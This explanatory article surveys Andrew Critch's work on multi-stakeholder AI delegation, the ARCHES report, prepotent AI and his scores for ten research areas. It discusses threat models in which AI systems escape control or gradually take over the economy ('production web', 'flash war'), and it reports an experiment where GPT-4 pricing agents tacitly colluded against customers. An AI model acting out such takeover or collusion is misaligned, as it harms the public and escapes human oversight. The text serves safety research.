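# Andrew Critch on accountability in machine learning and the failures of multi/multi delegation

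## Delegation from many people to many AI systems

Much of the technical research on catastrophic risk from AI starts from the case of one person giving a task to one machine, which has to do what the person wants. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has argued since 2020 that this leaves out the hardest dangers, which arise when many people and institutions hand tasks to many AI systems at once and the combined result is something nobody ordered and nobody clearly has to answer for. Critch therefore gives unusual weight to accountability in machine learning, meaning research that makes it easier to hold people or institutions answerable for the effects of systems that learn from data.

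Critch, a mathematician and research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley, builds on a report he wrote with David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at the Montreal institute Mila. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes twenty-nine directions for technical research that might lower the risk of human extinction. It deliberately leaves them unranked and discusses how work on each could backfire.

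### Basic terms

Five months later, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) defined existential safety as preventing AI technology from posing risks morally comparable to human extinction, or worse. ARCHES had used the narrower standard of extinction itself, on the grounds that people agree more readily about what extinction is than about what counts as a global catastrophe. AI safety is a much wider field that also includes preventing accidents such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian.

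Critch prefers to use "alignment" narrowly, to mean getting an AI system to try to do, or succeed in doing, what a person or institution wants. Some writers use the word for the larger aim of making AI good for humanity. Critch thinks that aim deserves its own name, because an AI system can do what its owner wants and still add to a danger that threatens everyone, including the owner.

ARCHES is organised around delegation, in which humans hand responsibility for a task to one or more AI systems. Critch and Krueger chose this idea partly because it treats the humans as the ones who act, so it needs no theory of what a machine believes or wants. They also chose it because it extends to groups, where the meaning of "alignment" becomes unclear. For example, if five owners disagree, it is unclear whom their shared system is aligned with. If a company runs fifty systems, each might need to be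 aligned, or only the fifty taken together.

A stakeholder is a person, or an institution so united that an AI system can treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger consider it an open research question when a real institution meets that standard. An AI system is any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate or share a maker, so a whole population of machines can count as one system.

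The humans always come first in the names of the combinations. In his later post, Critch added the two "zero-human" categories and sorted areas of research by the simplest human/AI arrangement each applies to.

| Combination | Arrangement | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Single/single | One stakeholder, one AI system | A person hands the driving to a car |
| Single/multi | One stakeholder, several systems | A company runs a fleet of delivery robots |
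| Multi/single | Several stakeholders, one system | A committee of institutions oversees one system that distributes electricity |
| Multi/multi | Several stakeholders, several systems | Passengers in self-driving cars from rival makers share a road |
| Zero/single | No human in the problem, one system | Research on how a system copes with unfamiliar conditions |
| Zero/multi | No human in the problem, several systems | Research that trains several systems together by trial and error |

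### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger wanted a threshold for danger that did not depend on a machine's general intelligence. They call an AI system or technology prepotent if its deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and if no group of humans living at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if every member suddenly agreed to try. Redirecting the transformation does not count as stopping it.

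This bar is lower than superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. A single strong ability might be enough. The candidates in ARCHES are technological autonomy (doing better science and engineering than the world's top experts combined), very fast self-replication, and the social skill to get nations to give up control of their resources. Similarly, a virus that gets past a large animal's immune system can kill the animal without being more intelligent than it in any ordinary sense. A system may also become prepotent after its release, and Critch and Krueger count that moment as a deployment of prepotent AI.

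Prepotent AI is not defined as lethal. Critch and Krueger link it to extinction with what they call the Human Fragility Argument. Humans need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air, liquid water and complicated food, while machines already operate under the ocean and on Mars. Most large changes to the planet would eventually break one of the conditions for human life if they kept compounding. Critch and Krueger call prepotent AI "misaligned" if humanity could not survive it.

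The argument is strongest for a system whose makers made no effort to ensure safety. Critch and Krueger do not claim to know how much effort would be enough. They cite the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose theory of "normal accidents" predicts catastrophic failure in complex, tightly coupled systems. They also cite studies of organisations that have run hazardous technology for decades without incident, including nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and American air traffic control.

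### How one owner and one system become many

Suppose a laboratory learns how to make one powerful AI system do what the laboratory wants. It has then solved single/single delegation for that system. Critch and Krueger list four pressures that would soon end this arrangement of one laboratory and one system.

Governments, companies and others have a strong motive to seek ownership or a share in the control of an AI system with large effects on the world. Its creators may never have agreed on how to use it, perhaps because they doubted that they would succeed in building it. As the stakes rise, they may start to disagree openly, and one stakeholder becomes several. The creators also have a commercial reason to duplicate the system and sell copies, and rival research groups that see what it can do have intellectual and economic reasons to replicate it.

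The first two pressures increase the number of people involved, and the last two increase the number of AI systems. Together they make up what Critch and Krueger call the multiplicity thesis, which holds that soon after people can delegate effectively to one powerful system, incentives will likely exist for more stakeholders to share control of it, for others to reproduce its capabilities, or for both. The thesis is a claim about incentives, and law or secrecy might restrain some of them. But the pressures work separately, so a ban on selling copies would not stop a rival from rebuilding the system from scratch.

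Progress on single/single delegation helps researchers study harder cases, because nobody can manage many systems without understanding one. But it can do damage when companies act on it. If a breakthrough leads several firms to release systems, each designed for its own customer, they immediately create a multi/multi situation in which no design team has allowed for how the systems will affect one another. Critch and Krueger therefore distinguish "research benefits" from "deployment benefits."

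Critch and Krueger set out an optimistic view on which nobody needs to prepare for that situation, because people who have good single/single tools will coordinate by ordinary political and social means. People have coordinated this way before. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol against chemicals called CFCs, only fourteen years after scientists discovered that CFCs damage the ozone layer. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a community without a formal hierarchy, has created and governed the internet's basic protocols by what its members call "rough consensus and running code".

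As an example supporting the pessimistic view, Critch and Krueger cite the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which they attribute to the algorithmic trading systems of competing stakeholders. Critch knows this business firsthand, having worked as an algorithmic stock trader at Jane Street Capital. They also cite the First World War, in which generals used outdated tactics against machine guns and mustard gas. In a thought experiment, they imagine that ten years from now half of all humans can think a thousand times faster than today. Science and diplomacy might flourish, or pollution might outpace every attempt to control it while a struggle for power turned violent.

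These precedents are inconclusive. Fourteen years is much longer than the single day of the flash crash, which weakens the optimists' case if AI systems interact at the speed of trading software. The crash is good evidence that interacting algorithms can surprise their owners, but because share prices recovered most of their losses the same day, it is only weak evidence that such a surprise would be fatal.

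Critch and Krueger decline to predict which view will prove right, but they state as a value judgement that it is wise to think in technical detail about multi/multi delegation, and about possible solutions, before the world is unstable enough to need them. The best support for this comes later in the report, where they note that societies usually learn to correct a premature deployment by living through its consequences, which is impossible if the consequence is extinction.

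### Harm without a single developer

ARCHES classifies the routes to an unsurvivable deployment by whether the developers failed to see that their technology was, or would become, prepotent, whether they failed to see that it was misaligned, and whether it escaped against their wishes or they released it on purpose. Before any of these distinctions comes the question of whether a single team was primarily responsible for the technology. If not, Critch and Krueger call the case uncoordinated development. The questions about knowledge and intention then no longer apply, because there is no one team whose knowledge and intentions an investigator could examine.

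Their main example has two groups. Group A deploys a powerful AI system to manage an online service for machine-learning development. The system is not prepotent, because it lacks some key cognitive ability. At around the same time, Group B publishes an open-source algorithm. Group A's system learns about the algorithm, uses it to acquire the missing ability, and becomes prepotent. Nobody has made a coordinated effort to keep the combination safe for humans, so by the fragility argument it is probably unsafe.

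Critch and Krueger write that one could argue neither group was solely responsible. A court might still find both at fault, and might be harder on Group A for running a system that could absorb outside code. But each group could have examined its own product honestly and found nothing prepotent in it. Some members might even have foreseen the outcome and carried on because each group's local incentives favoured continuing, much as countries keep emitting carbon when each gains from its own emissions. Critch and Krueger describe "AI pollution" that builds up as capabilities become public. As a remedy, they propose a respected assessment of publicly available algorithms and hardware that considers what people or machines could make by combining them.

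A different difficulty arises when one AI system builds another. If System A builds System B, and System B brings about conditions that humans cannot survive, Critch and Krueger ask in a footnote whether System A also brought them about. They leave the question open, but anyone who certifies that System A will never cause such a disaster must first decide whether System B's acts count.

They return to the problem in Direction 18, on "purpose inheritance", which concerns how the things a system creates, and whatever those create in turn, could keep a purpose such as human survival. They count a system as creating another whether it does so as part of its own plan, as a tool in someone's hands, or by accident. One approach is to design systems that never create descendants, but this requires a workable test for what a descendant is. Most theoretical models of AI assume a clean boundary between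 the system and its surroundings, but real machines are part of the physical world and have no such boundary. A company that builds an AI system is the system's ancestor, so the question about System A applies equally to the company.

In the third case, people lose influence over the economy without any laboratory making a dramatic mistake. Idealistic people set up autonomous corporations, firms that run without human managers, to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more transparent or efficient. These corporations outcompete and replace human institutions. Other autonomous corporations move into mining, oil drilling and forestry and supply the first group with raw materials. At some point the corporations can sustain and expand an economy with no humans in it. People then have no way to influence the machine economy because they have nothing to trade that it needs.

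Because an AI system can be any collection of automated units, this economy as a whole could be prepotent even if no firm within it is. Nobody would have decided to launch it, although somebody launched each corporation. Its consumption of resources and its waste would endanger humans by default, unless the leading corporations agreed to provide something like social assistance and environmental protection for reasons that don't depend on what humans produce.

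The scenario depends on many conditions, the most important being that automation extends to raw materials and that governments do not intervene. Critch and Krueger present it as a possibility to guard against and do not estimate its probability. Critch returned to such stories in 2021, using the term "robust agent-agnostic processes" for social processes that continue in the same direction even if the particular agents carrying them out are replaced.

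The Future of Life Institute (2020), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, interviewed Critch about ARCHES for its podcast, and he went further than the report in judging which risks are most likely. According to the podcast's notes, he thinks existential risk is most likely to come from externalities (costs that fall on outsiders) created by multiple AI systems and stakeholders in competition, where industry has no natural incentive to address them. The notes also list a diffusion of responsibility for problems that commercial incentives don't cover.

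That diffusion complicates the obvious remedy of bringing more parties into the oversight of powerful systems. Critch and Krueger see an advantage in this remedy, because if two groups govern a system and both would suffer from a disaster, public safety has two advocates. Each group can also check the other's peculiar appetite for risk. But they warn that extra members can also make coordination harder and diffuse responsibility for the very issues that everyone knows concern everyone.

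### What the multi/multi directions ask for

The last four of the twenty-nine directions deal with many stakeholders and many systems.

Direction 26 is to study what computing power, data and other resources would be necessary or sufficient for a group to build prepotent AI. Regulators could then distinguish between computing that is obviously safe, computing that calls for the developer's own precautions, computing that needs outside oversight, and computing that nobody should do. American farm regulations already use thresholds for production, land area or fuel storage. One drawback is that many developers would stay just under the threshold, as many drivers do with speed limits.

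Direction 27, social contract learning, concerns AI systems that respect the unwritten terms on which people and institutions live together. The test bed is traffic among self-driving cars. When two cars meet, each must protect its own passenger well enough to keep them as a customer while respecting the other car, and thousands of cars together must avoid jams that no single car causes.

Direction 28 concerns tampering. A set of systems may be safe together only as long as no stakeholder secretly alters one of them, so Critch and Krueger suggest ways to disguise program code and to monitor access to powerful hardware. The same techniques could lock out people who need to repair a dangerous system.

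Direction 29 is a search for "human-compatible equilibria", economic and social roles in which nobody has much reason to replace a person with a machine. Critch and Krueger illustrate the opposite with a business owner who outsources the layout of her blog, then the headlines and finally the writing, because she has little choice given her competitors' search rankings. Program equilibrium, a concept from game theory, provides a formal starting point. Two players each submit a computer program, and neither wants to change theirs after seeing the other's. The proposed next step is to replace one program with a model of a human. Success would carry a risk, because the same mathematics might help machines form stable arrangements that exclude humans.

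None of the twenty-nine directions is devoted to accountability. Direction 26 comes closest, with registration and audits that would let outsiders examine a developer's work. Elsewhere, Critch and Krueger mention accountability in passing. They list it with fairness and transparency among present-day ethical problems that could become matters of survival as AI grows more powerful. In Direction 16 they suggest that teams of AI systems keep readable records of their communications, as employees leave a paper trail. In Direction 17 they recommend a human at every level of a hierarchy of machines, partly because existing law already covers people in a chain of command, and they remark that "punishability" would be a less euphemistic word for accountability. Critch did not treat accountability in machine learning as a separate research area until his November 2020 post. It is the only one of the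 ten areas assessed there that he classed as multi/multi.

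## Whether aligning each AI system is enough

Critch wrote his November 2020 post partly because he feared that alignment research would succeed and that people would then consider the problem solved. He attributes about half of his motivation to the concern that alignment is inadequate for existential safety. He had a similar worry in 2011, when he spent some months thinking about a talk by the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng and concluded that deep learning would take off and create a need for alignment work, which AI researchers then considered premature. By 2020 he expected alignment to take off and create a need for what he called "AI civility", which many alignment researchers considered premature.

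### The "alignment revolution"

Critch expects that if companies learn to build AI that is powerful enough to transform society and reliably does what an individual customer wants, they will face strong pressure to sell it. Selling it would bring in money and information about users, while hoarding it would look antisocial. Sales would also let the public see what the technology can do and adjust to it, and political leaders would be happier if technical leaders shared it. He therefore expects these capabilities to spread widely, in line with the multiplicity thesis, and calls the result the "alignment revolution". He admits that he could be wrong about this and welcomes research on the case where a few companies keep the technology to themselves.

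Once everyone has a capable system pursuing their aims, society becomes much harder to understand. Unless humanity works hard to keep society's overall structure simple, people lose track of important developments and then can no longer hold the international economy accountable for keeping them happy and alive.

Events also start happening too quickly for humans to monitor. Critch concludes that algorithms will have to hold other algorithms accountable for their combined behaviour, so an "algorithmic society" will need an "algorithmic government". He considers whether people could agree to stop or slow their use of the new tools until the law catches up. He doubts that present legal norms are developed enough to manage such an economy, though he thinks they are much better than the replacements many computer scientists propose. He also does not want to leave the design of algorithmic government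 to future AI systems, because people who had not worked on the questions could not check whether the answers were reasonable.

Critch's claim about understanding is the weakest part of his argument, because he doesn't show that the world's complexity would grow faster than people's understanding of it. Aligned AI would make the world more complicated, but it would also give people better tools for following what happens in it.

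### A million operations

A short calculation elsewhere in the post makes a more general point about scale. Critch lists six kinds of event:

- a person delegates a task to an AI system
- a system makes a consequential decision and acts on it
- a company deploys a system in a new setting
- a system builds or upgrades another system
- two systems interact, possibly affecting outsiders
- an hour passes in which AI technology has more control over the Earth than humans do

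He imagines any of these happening at least a million times, which he calls a modest number given the world's population. (For the last item, a million hours is about 114 years.) If each event avoids catastrophe with probability p, and failures are independent, then all n events avoid it with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.9999994 and n = 1,000,000, this is about e^(−0.6), or 55%, so humanity has only slightly better than even odds even if each event is 99.99994% safe. For 99% confidence, the chance of failure per event would have to fall from six in ten million to about one in a hundred million.

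Ordinary testing cannot establish figures like these. Critch asks how anyone could know that an operation is safe to perform a million times when it was safe the first thousand times in a controlled setting and the setting keeps changing. Even in a fixed setting, a thousand trials without a failure only rule out, with 95% confidence, failure rates above roughly three in a thousand, which is 5,000 times the rate in Critch's example.

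The 55% figure assumes that failures are independent. If each operation is 99.99994% safe, the chance that all million are safe can range from 40%, when no two failures ever coincide and the risks add up, to 99.99994%, when a single shared flaw makes either all or none of the operations fail. Real AI systems probably lie in between, because many users run copies of the same few models. Shared flaws improve the odds of having no failures, but they make a failure harder to contain. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* describes how one unusual input can cause similar agents to fail together, each with high confidence, so that a human supervisor takes their agreement as confirmation.

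Critch also gives a figure for harms that accumulate, such as pollution, but it is too small by a factor of ten. To keep the total harm from a million operations below 100 units of "societal destruction", each operation must average less than 0.0001 units. Critch writes 0.00001, which would cap the total at 10 units. The calculation holds even if the harms are not independent, because their averages still add up.

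In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Critch's ARCHES co-author Krueger explains why companies might accept small risks of this kind. He calls the problem the "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, but the incentive to deploy a somewhat better one is huge, because it does many useful things even though it is still untrustworthy. Krueger imagines making a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. If a million developers each independently took that risk, the chance that none of their systems killed everyone would be about 37%.

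The arithmetic is a good reason to distrust safety standards set for one product at a time. It doesn't show that the failures will come from interactions between well-aligned systems. Only one of Critch's six events is an interaction between AI systems, and someone who thinks alignment is the main problem could use the same numbers to argue for much better alignment.

### Whether existing institutions could cope

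In the comments on Critch's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked why familiar institutions could not handle the problems left over once each AI system is aligned. He argued that a technique that makes an AI system serve a person can also make it serve an organisation, so people can keep forming firms and governments, which will use AI. Systems representing individuals can deal with one another in markets and democracies. If society becomes hard to follow, AI that represents people well can help them understand it and intervene, which Christiano considers a single/single problem. He agreed that many important problems would remain, but asked which of them called for new technical research. He preferred improving the institutions directly, which he didn't think computer scientists were the best people to do, and making AI better at the tasks that help guide society.

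Critch replied that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual agency does not make society healthier and might hasten a destructive outcome. In his view, an AI system must fit into society as well as serve its user, and this depends on its structure as well as its objective. Other people need to be able to see what it is doing and that it is beneficial and fair. Otherwise they will fight over it, and the instability and competition will raise the risk of extinction. Critch thought such systems were necessary to reduce existential risk to a level he called tolerable, below 3% or 1%.

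One response is that owners who want to avoid these fights could tell their aligned systems to be more transparent. Critch had considered this, but said he would rather build systems that suit society from the beginning than hope they would discover that their users wanted them to change. His answer doesn't settle whether owners under competitive pressure would want that change at all, which became the main question in the later debate.

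Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, restated the dispute as a race among three kinds of progress: in AI capability, in "atomic" alignment (one system with one user), and in "social" alignment (all systems together with society as a whole). Kosoy described three outcomes:

| Outcome | What keeps pace with capability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Neither kind of alignment | AI serves no user, and the future contains virtually nothing people value |
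| B | Atomic alignment only | A small minority gains absolute power and abuses it, or factions go to war |
| C | Both kinds | AI serves humanity as a whole |

Which kind of alignment deserves more work depends on how fast each would progress anyway, how hard each is, whether one requires the other, and how bad outcome B would be for people outside the elite. Kosoy was less convinced than Critch that social alignment should be the main focus and asked for more detailed arguments about these factors. Christiano doubted that technical work could do much about outcome B, because a group that already has overwhelming power has little reason to adopt techniques for sharing it. Kosoy answered that governments might have to enforce wide access to AI by regulation, much as the state now keeps a monopoly on violence.

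Critch named two ways alignment might help existential safety. It could serve as a metaphor for the global problem, or people could use aligned AI to govern other dangerous technology, an approach he considered close to taking over the world in the name of safety. The AI researcher Daniel Filan pointed out a more ordinary benefit, that alignment lets people build powerful systems that behave as planned. If such systems are hard to control and their failures could be catastrophic, alignment is necessary but not sufficient.

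Filan's point is compatible with the claim that alignment is inadequate. Filan was disputing the further claim that extra alignment work does little good, which Critch bases on his expectation that companies will do the work anyway. (Critch's scores also reflect his view that this work speeds up deployment.) Another commenter, Nisan, doubted that a product good enough to pass internal review and avoid immediate lawsuits would be aligned enough not to end the world.

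A commenter named Ofer suggested that Critch would be more optimistic about single/single research if he expected a fast takeoff, in which AI goes abruptly from modest to overwhelming ability. This seems right if a single system pulls so far ahead that rivals have no time to copy it. There would then be no multi/multi stage to prepare for, and the outcome would depend on whether that one system was aligned. The argument doesn't cover a fast takeoff among several competitors, which Critch discussed the following year.

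### The production web

In March 2021 Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a set of stories in which humanity dies out although no single human or machine is the cause. An everyday example of a RAAP is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. It may even be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to keep just one person away from the restaurant. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, says that roles, such as producer and consumer in a market, explain the outcome of such a process better than the choices of particular firms do.

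The main story resembles the ARCHES scenario of autonomous corporations, but it begins inside ordinary companies, with software that can do nearly all of a manager's work. Companies that refuse to automate fall behind, and the automated ones increasingly trade with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Human workers leave with generous severance packages. Goods become very cheap, so it is difficult to show in court that the companies harm anyone, and once they switch to digital currencies, auditors can no longer follow their transactions. Even the boards cannot tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people are certain that something is wrong, the companies' facilities are too well defended and too closely tied to basic needs to shut down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water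 and oxygen.

Critch then changes the details. In one version, the companies automate engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter ones relax their rules or lose influence. In a fast version, autonomous trading organisations go from a first software release to deals with nearly every major company in 150 days. Every version ends the same way because competitive pressure to produce rewards whoever takes the next step. Critch adds a "flash war", in which two countries set up systems to detect an attack and respond by annihilating the attacker. One system malfunctions and everyone dies, whether the retaliation is automatic or comes from officers who trust a false alarm.

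One remedy is to give every agent strong preferences against human extinction. Another is to reduce the competitive pressure and introduce more cooperative ways for agents to interact. Critch calls both valuable and arguably necessary.

In the comments on the RAAPs post, Christiano and Kosoy both objected that the companies in the story are simply misaligned. Christiano asked why a firm that served its shareholders would stop benefiting them, and why an aligned chief executive would not explain to the board where things were heading. Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree, and that tiny shortfalls compound over many decisions, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. He imagined an automated chief executive that at first checks in regularly with its board. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to check in less, and it warns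 the board that its decisions will match their wishes less closely. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards fail to reach an agreement. Christiano replied that a system that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they want is a central example of what alignment research is supposed to prevent.

They also disagreed about how much a company loses by caring about people. Christiano estimated that if the average investor saves 99% of income and a humane one saves 95%, the humane investor's share of the world falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate, the loss is closer to a third, which makes Christiano's case stronger. Critch worried about an earlier stage, in which a subculture that cares only about power gains small advantages that nobody thinks worth regulating,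 and others copy it to keep up. Christiano asked for a concrete example of American and Chinese producers cooperating with each other against the interests of their own countries. Critch suggested that monopolies might agree to charge each other less, and said he would try to sort out the confusions in a new post.

Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, objected that a few powers, mainly China and the United States with its allies, could force a slowdown. He argued that their leaders have strong reasons to avoid dying, and that honest AI advisers would warn them in time. One reader replied by describing a flash war in which the military systems are aligned but bargain badly, and leaders overestimate the systems' competence. Shulman thought leaders were unlikely to give irreversible control to systems so poor at forecasting.

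Christiano and Shulman had the stronger argument about the story as written, because it describes the companies' true objectives as opaque networks of parameters left over from training, which is hard to reconcile with each system being well aligned. But Critch's account of the boards describes a real dilemma, since a company may knowingly accept worse alignment to stay in business. In that case, better alignment techniques and better agreements between companies would both help. Critch put the chance of a fatal race between two or more cultures this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single system at most at about 3%.

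### Obedient AI and people who accept extinction

By October 2024 Critch was far more pessimistic. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he gave humanity about a 15% chance of surviving the development of AI. He put the chance of extinction after losing control of one of the first artificial general intelligences (AGIs, systems with broadly human-level ability) at 35%. He put the chance of extinction through "industrial dehumanization", in which people gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and die from pollution, exhausted resources or war, at another 50%. In comments published under the title *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch confirmed that the two figures don't overlap and together cover about 25 years. They imply that if humanity avoids extinction from losing control of an early AGI, it has about a 77% chance of dying from industrial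 dehumanization. Critch presents these numbers as personal forecasts, not as results derived from data.

He now divides industry into a machine economy (mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing, freight) and a human economy (health care, farming, education, entertainment). The machine economy can grow while the human economy declines. He also introduces "successionism", the acceptance of machines as a species that will replace humanity. Critch expects 1–10% of people to tolerate this replacement, out of selfishness, short-sightedness, dislike of humanity or devotion to AI, and to gain power as it proceeds. From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he thinks that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel this way.

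This avoids Christiano's earlier objection, because the AI systems can obey their owners perfectly and the owners don't mind if humanity ends. Technical work on obedience doesn't address the owners' indifference, so Critch wants to strengthen industries that serve humans, and he started a health-care company himself. He also supports rules that require human involvement in industry, for reasons such as accountability.

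However, the argument now depends on a small minority defeating everyone else. One commenter noted that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most economic and political power, and that the harder task might be agreeing that the danger is real. Another asked how human industries could keep their political protection without the power to enforce it. Critch replied that they couldn't, and that people must keep some economic or political power over machines to survive.

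### Research since 2025

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, including Krueger, generalizes the argument. Economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they need people to work, consume, vote and fight. As AI takes over these roles, that need weakens, and people lose influence in one area after another. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could lead to an existential catastrophe without a sudden leap in capability or openly hostile AI. Their argument improves on the production web by explaining why institutions that work today might stop working, which Christiano had asked about in 2020. The argument is theoretical and doesn't estimate how likely the process is to end in extinction rather than poverty or loss of political power.

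*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines this scenario along with one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It identifies an assumption common to such accounts, that technology keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. The assumption matters because a slow process leaves time for interruptions, which could include a war, a depression or a popular revolt against automation.

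The remedies may also lie mostly outside AI research. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. It traces a path from the displacement of human labour to people being unable to afford to survive. Much of the work of preventing this would be managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. This supports Critch's view that aligning each system is not enough, but also Christiano's suspicion that much of the remaining work is not computer science.

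*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts the ways that groups of AI agents can fail into three types. In miscoordination, agents fail to work together although they want the same thing. In conflict, they fight because they want different things. In collusion, they cooperate when people would prefer that they compete. The paper does not estimate the probability of extinction.

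*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, 2024) provides experimental evidence for collusion. The researchers had pairs of agents based on GPT-4 set prices for rival firms in a simulated market over 300 rounds. Each agent saw recent prices and its own results, and could leave itself written notes for later rounds. The researchers asked the agents to maximise long-run profit and never told them to collude. Prices still settled above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far above. Judging by their notes, the agents kept prices high partly to avoid price wars.

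Each agent did roughly what its owner would have wanted, and customers paid higher prices as a result. This is a clear, small example of Critch's core claim that systems can serve their users while harming outsiders. But the experiment is a poor model of the production web, because its competition was too weak and goods became expensive, whereas fierce competition in the production web makes goods abundant and cheap. The profits also went to the firms' owners, so the experiment doesn't supply the example Christiano asked for, in which automated firms cooperate with one another at their own principals' expense.

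## Critch's scores for ten research areas

Critch wrote his November 2020 post mainly for researchers deciding what to work on. If aligning each AI system is not enough, some other technical work must matter more, and Critch looks for it by scoring ten existing research areas on three measures:

- Helpfulness to existential safety depends on what an area's results are likely to make possible, and whether that reduces the danger.
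- Educational value is how much better a researcher who cares about existential safety would become at working on it by studying the area.
- Neglect is how far an area's technical progress falls short of what Critch thinks is needed. He scores it for 2015 and 2020 and forecasts it for 2030.

Critch lowers an area's helpfulness score for likely misuse, such as companies doing something dangerous with the results, because he doesn't assume that only people trying to prevent extinction will use them. Excitement about an area lowers its neglect score only if it has led to progress.

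Critch calls the scores "entirely subjective" and says he gave essentially no weight to other researchers' judgement. He also leaves out topics that had received little technical work, such as how to make an AI system try to do what someone wants, whether or not it succeeds.

| Area | What researchers study | Simplest arrangement | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect 2015 | Neglect 2020 | Neglect 2030 |
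|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Keeping a system reliable when conditions change | Zero/single | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | The basic theory of agents and decisions | Zero/single | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several systems together by trial and error | Zero/multi | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | Learning what people want in a form that can guide a system | Single/single | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
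| Side-effect minimization | Pursuing a goal without causing other harm | Single/single | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human–robot interaction | How people and machines deal with each other | Single/single | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | Making a system's reasoning understandable | Single/single | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | Making decisions fair under a stated definition | Multi/single | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
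| Computational social choice | Turning many people's preferences into a group decision | Multi/single | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Making people or institutions answerable for a system's effects | Multi/multi | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

All scores are out of 10. The areas are ordered from the simplest arrangement of humans and AI systems to the most complex, and helpfulness scores tend to rise with complexity.

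### Governance demands

Most of the high scores depend on a theory about how technical research affects politics. Critch thinks computer scientists can help most by anticipating the governance demands of the next 10 to 30 years and publishing methods that would satisfy them. A governance demand is social or political pressure for AI technology to produce or avoid some effect on society as a whole, such as pressure for AI to be fair or not to cause human extinction.

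Governments and professional bodies seldom adopt a rule that looks technically impossible. If nobody knows how to reduce unfairness in a loan-approval model, lenders can call a demand for fairness unreasonable, perhaps sincerely. That becomes harder once researchers publish methods that work. A lender that adopts the methods gives further evidence that others could too, and people start to expect fairness to become a legal or professional standard. Critch calls this "legitimizing" the demand. Companies can't call the demand impossible for as long if the necessary algorithms are one year of research away as they can if the algorithms are ten years away.

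Critch warns researchers not to exaggerate how complete their solutions are, since this would make people trust such evidence less. Sometimes research shows that a demand can't be fully met. His reading list on fairness includes a 2017 paper by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who proved that a risk score generally can't satisfy several natural definitions of fairness at once. The result still helps regulators choose a definition that companies can meet.

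The theory applies only where a lack of methods holds back regulation. One commenter, William_S, asked for more detailed examples of future demands that could not be met without research in these areas. Critch's post names the areas but gives few such examples.

### Reasons for the other scores

Interpretability gets 8/10 partly because developers who understand a system's reasoning are less likely to misjudge it. But Critch thinks its most important use may be diplomatic. Institutions that rely heavily on AI could become opaque to one another, and rival countries could agree on treaties more easily if they could see how each other's systems work.

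Computational social choice gets 7/10 because Critch expects a growing demand for AI that society as a whole can control. Fairness gets 6/10. It responds to an existing demand and makes researchers think about values that serve everyone, and Critch hopes it will discourage small groups from putting humanity at risk without giving everyone a say. Human–robot interaction also gets 6/10 because it forces researchers to think about real people. Critch would like most AI researchers to move into this area, although some of its results can help machines deceive humans.

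Research on side effects (4/10) mostly deals with accidents, in which a system does a task badly for its own user. Critch is more worried about harm to outsiders, especially harm caused by two systems interacting, because the law handles harms better when one party is clearly responsible. Multi-agent reinforcement learning gets 2/10. He expects companies to use it to deploy fleets of fast-acting machines, and even research on making the machines cooperate could help them cooperate with each other at the expense of humans.

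Agent foundations gets 3/10 for a different reason. Critch thinks it could be extremely helpful if researchers apply it to fairness, interpretability or accountability. But a deep understanding of decisions could also help advertisers control public opinion, or help someone build a powerful system that is incompatible with human survival. Raemon, a commenter initially surprised by this score, pointed out that the table doesn't distinguish areas that help little from areas that are both helpful and harmful. This matters when choosing a project, because a careful researcher can do a lot of good in an area that is both.

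### Combining the measures

Critch doesn't combine his measures into a single ranking. As an illustration, one could multiply each area's helpfulness score by its neglect score for 2020, since extra work should do the most good in areas that are both useful and underdeveloped. Accountability then comes first with 56, followed by interpretability with 48 and computational social choice with 35. Robustness gets 3 and preference learning gets 1.

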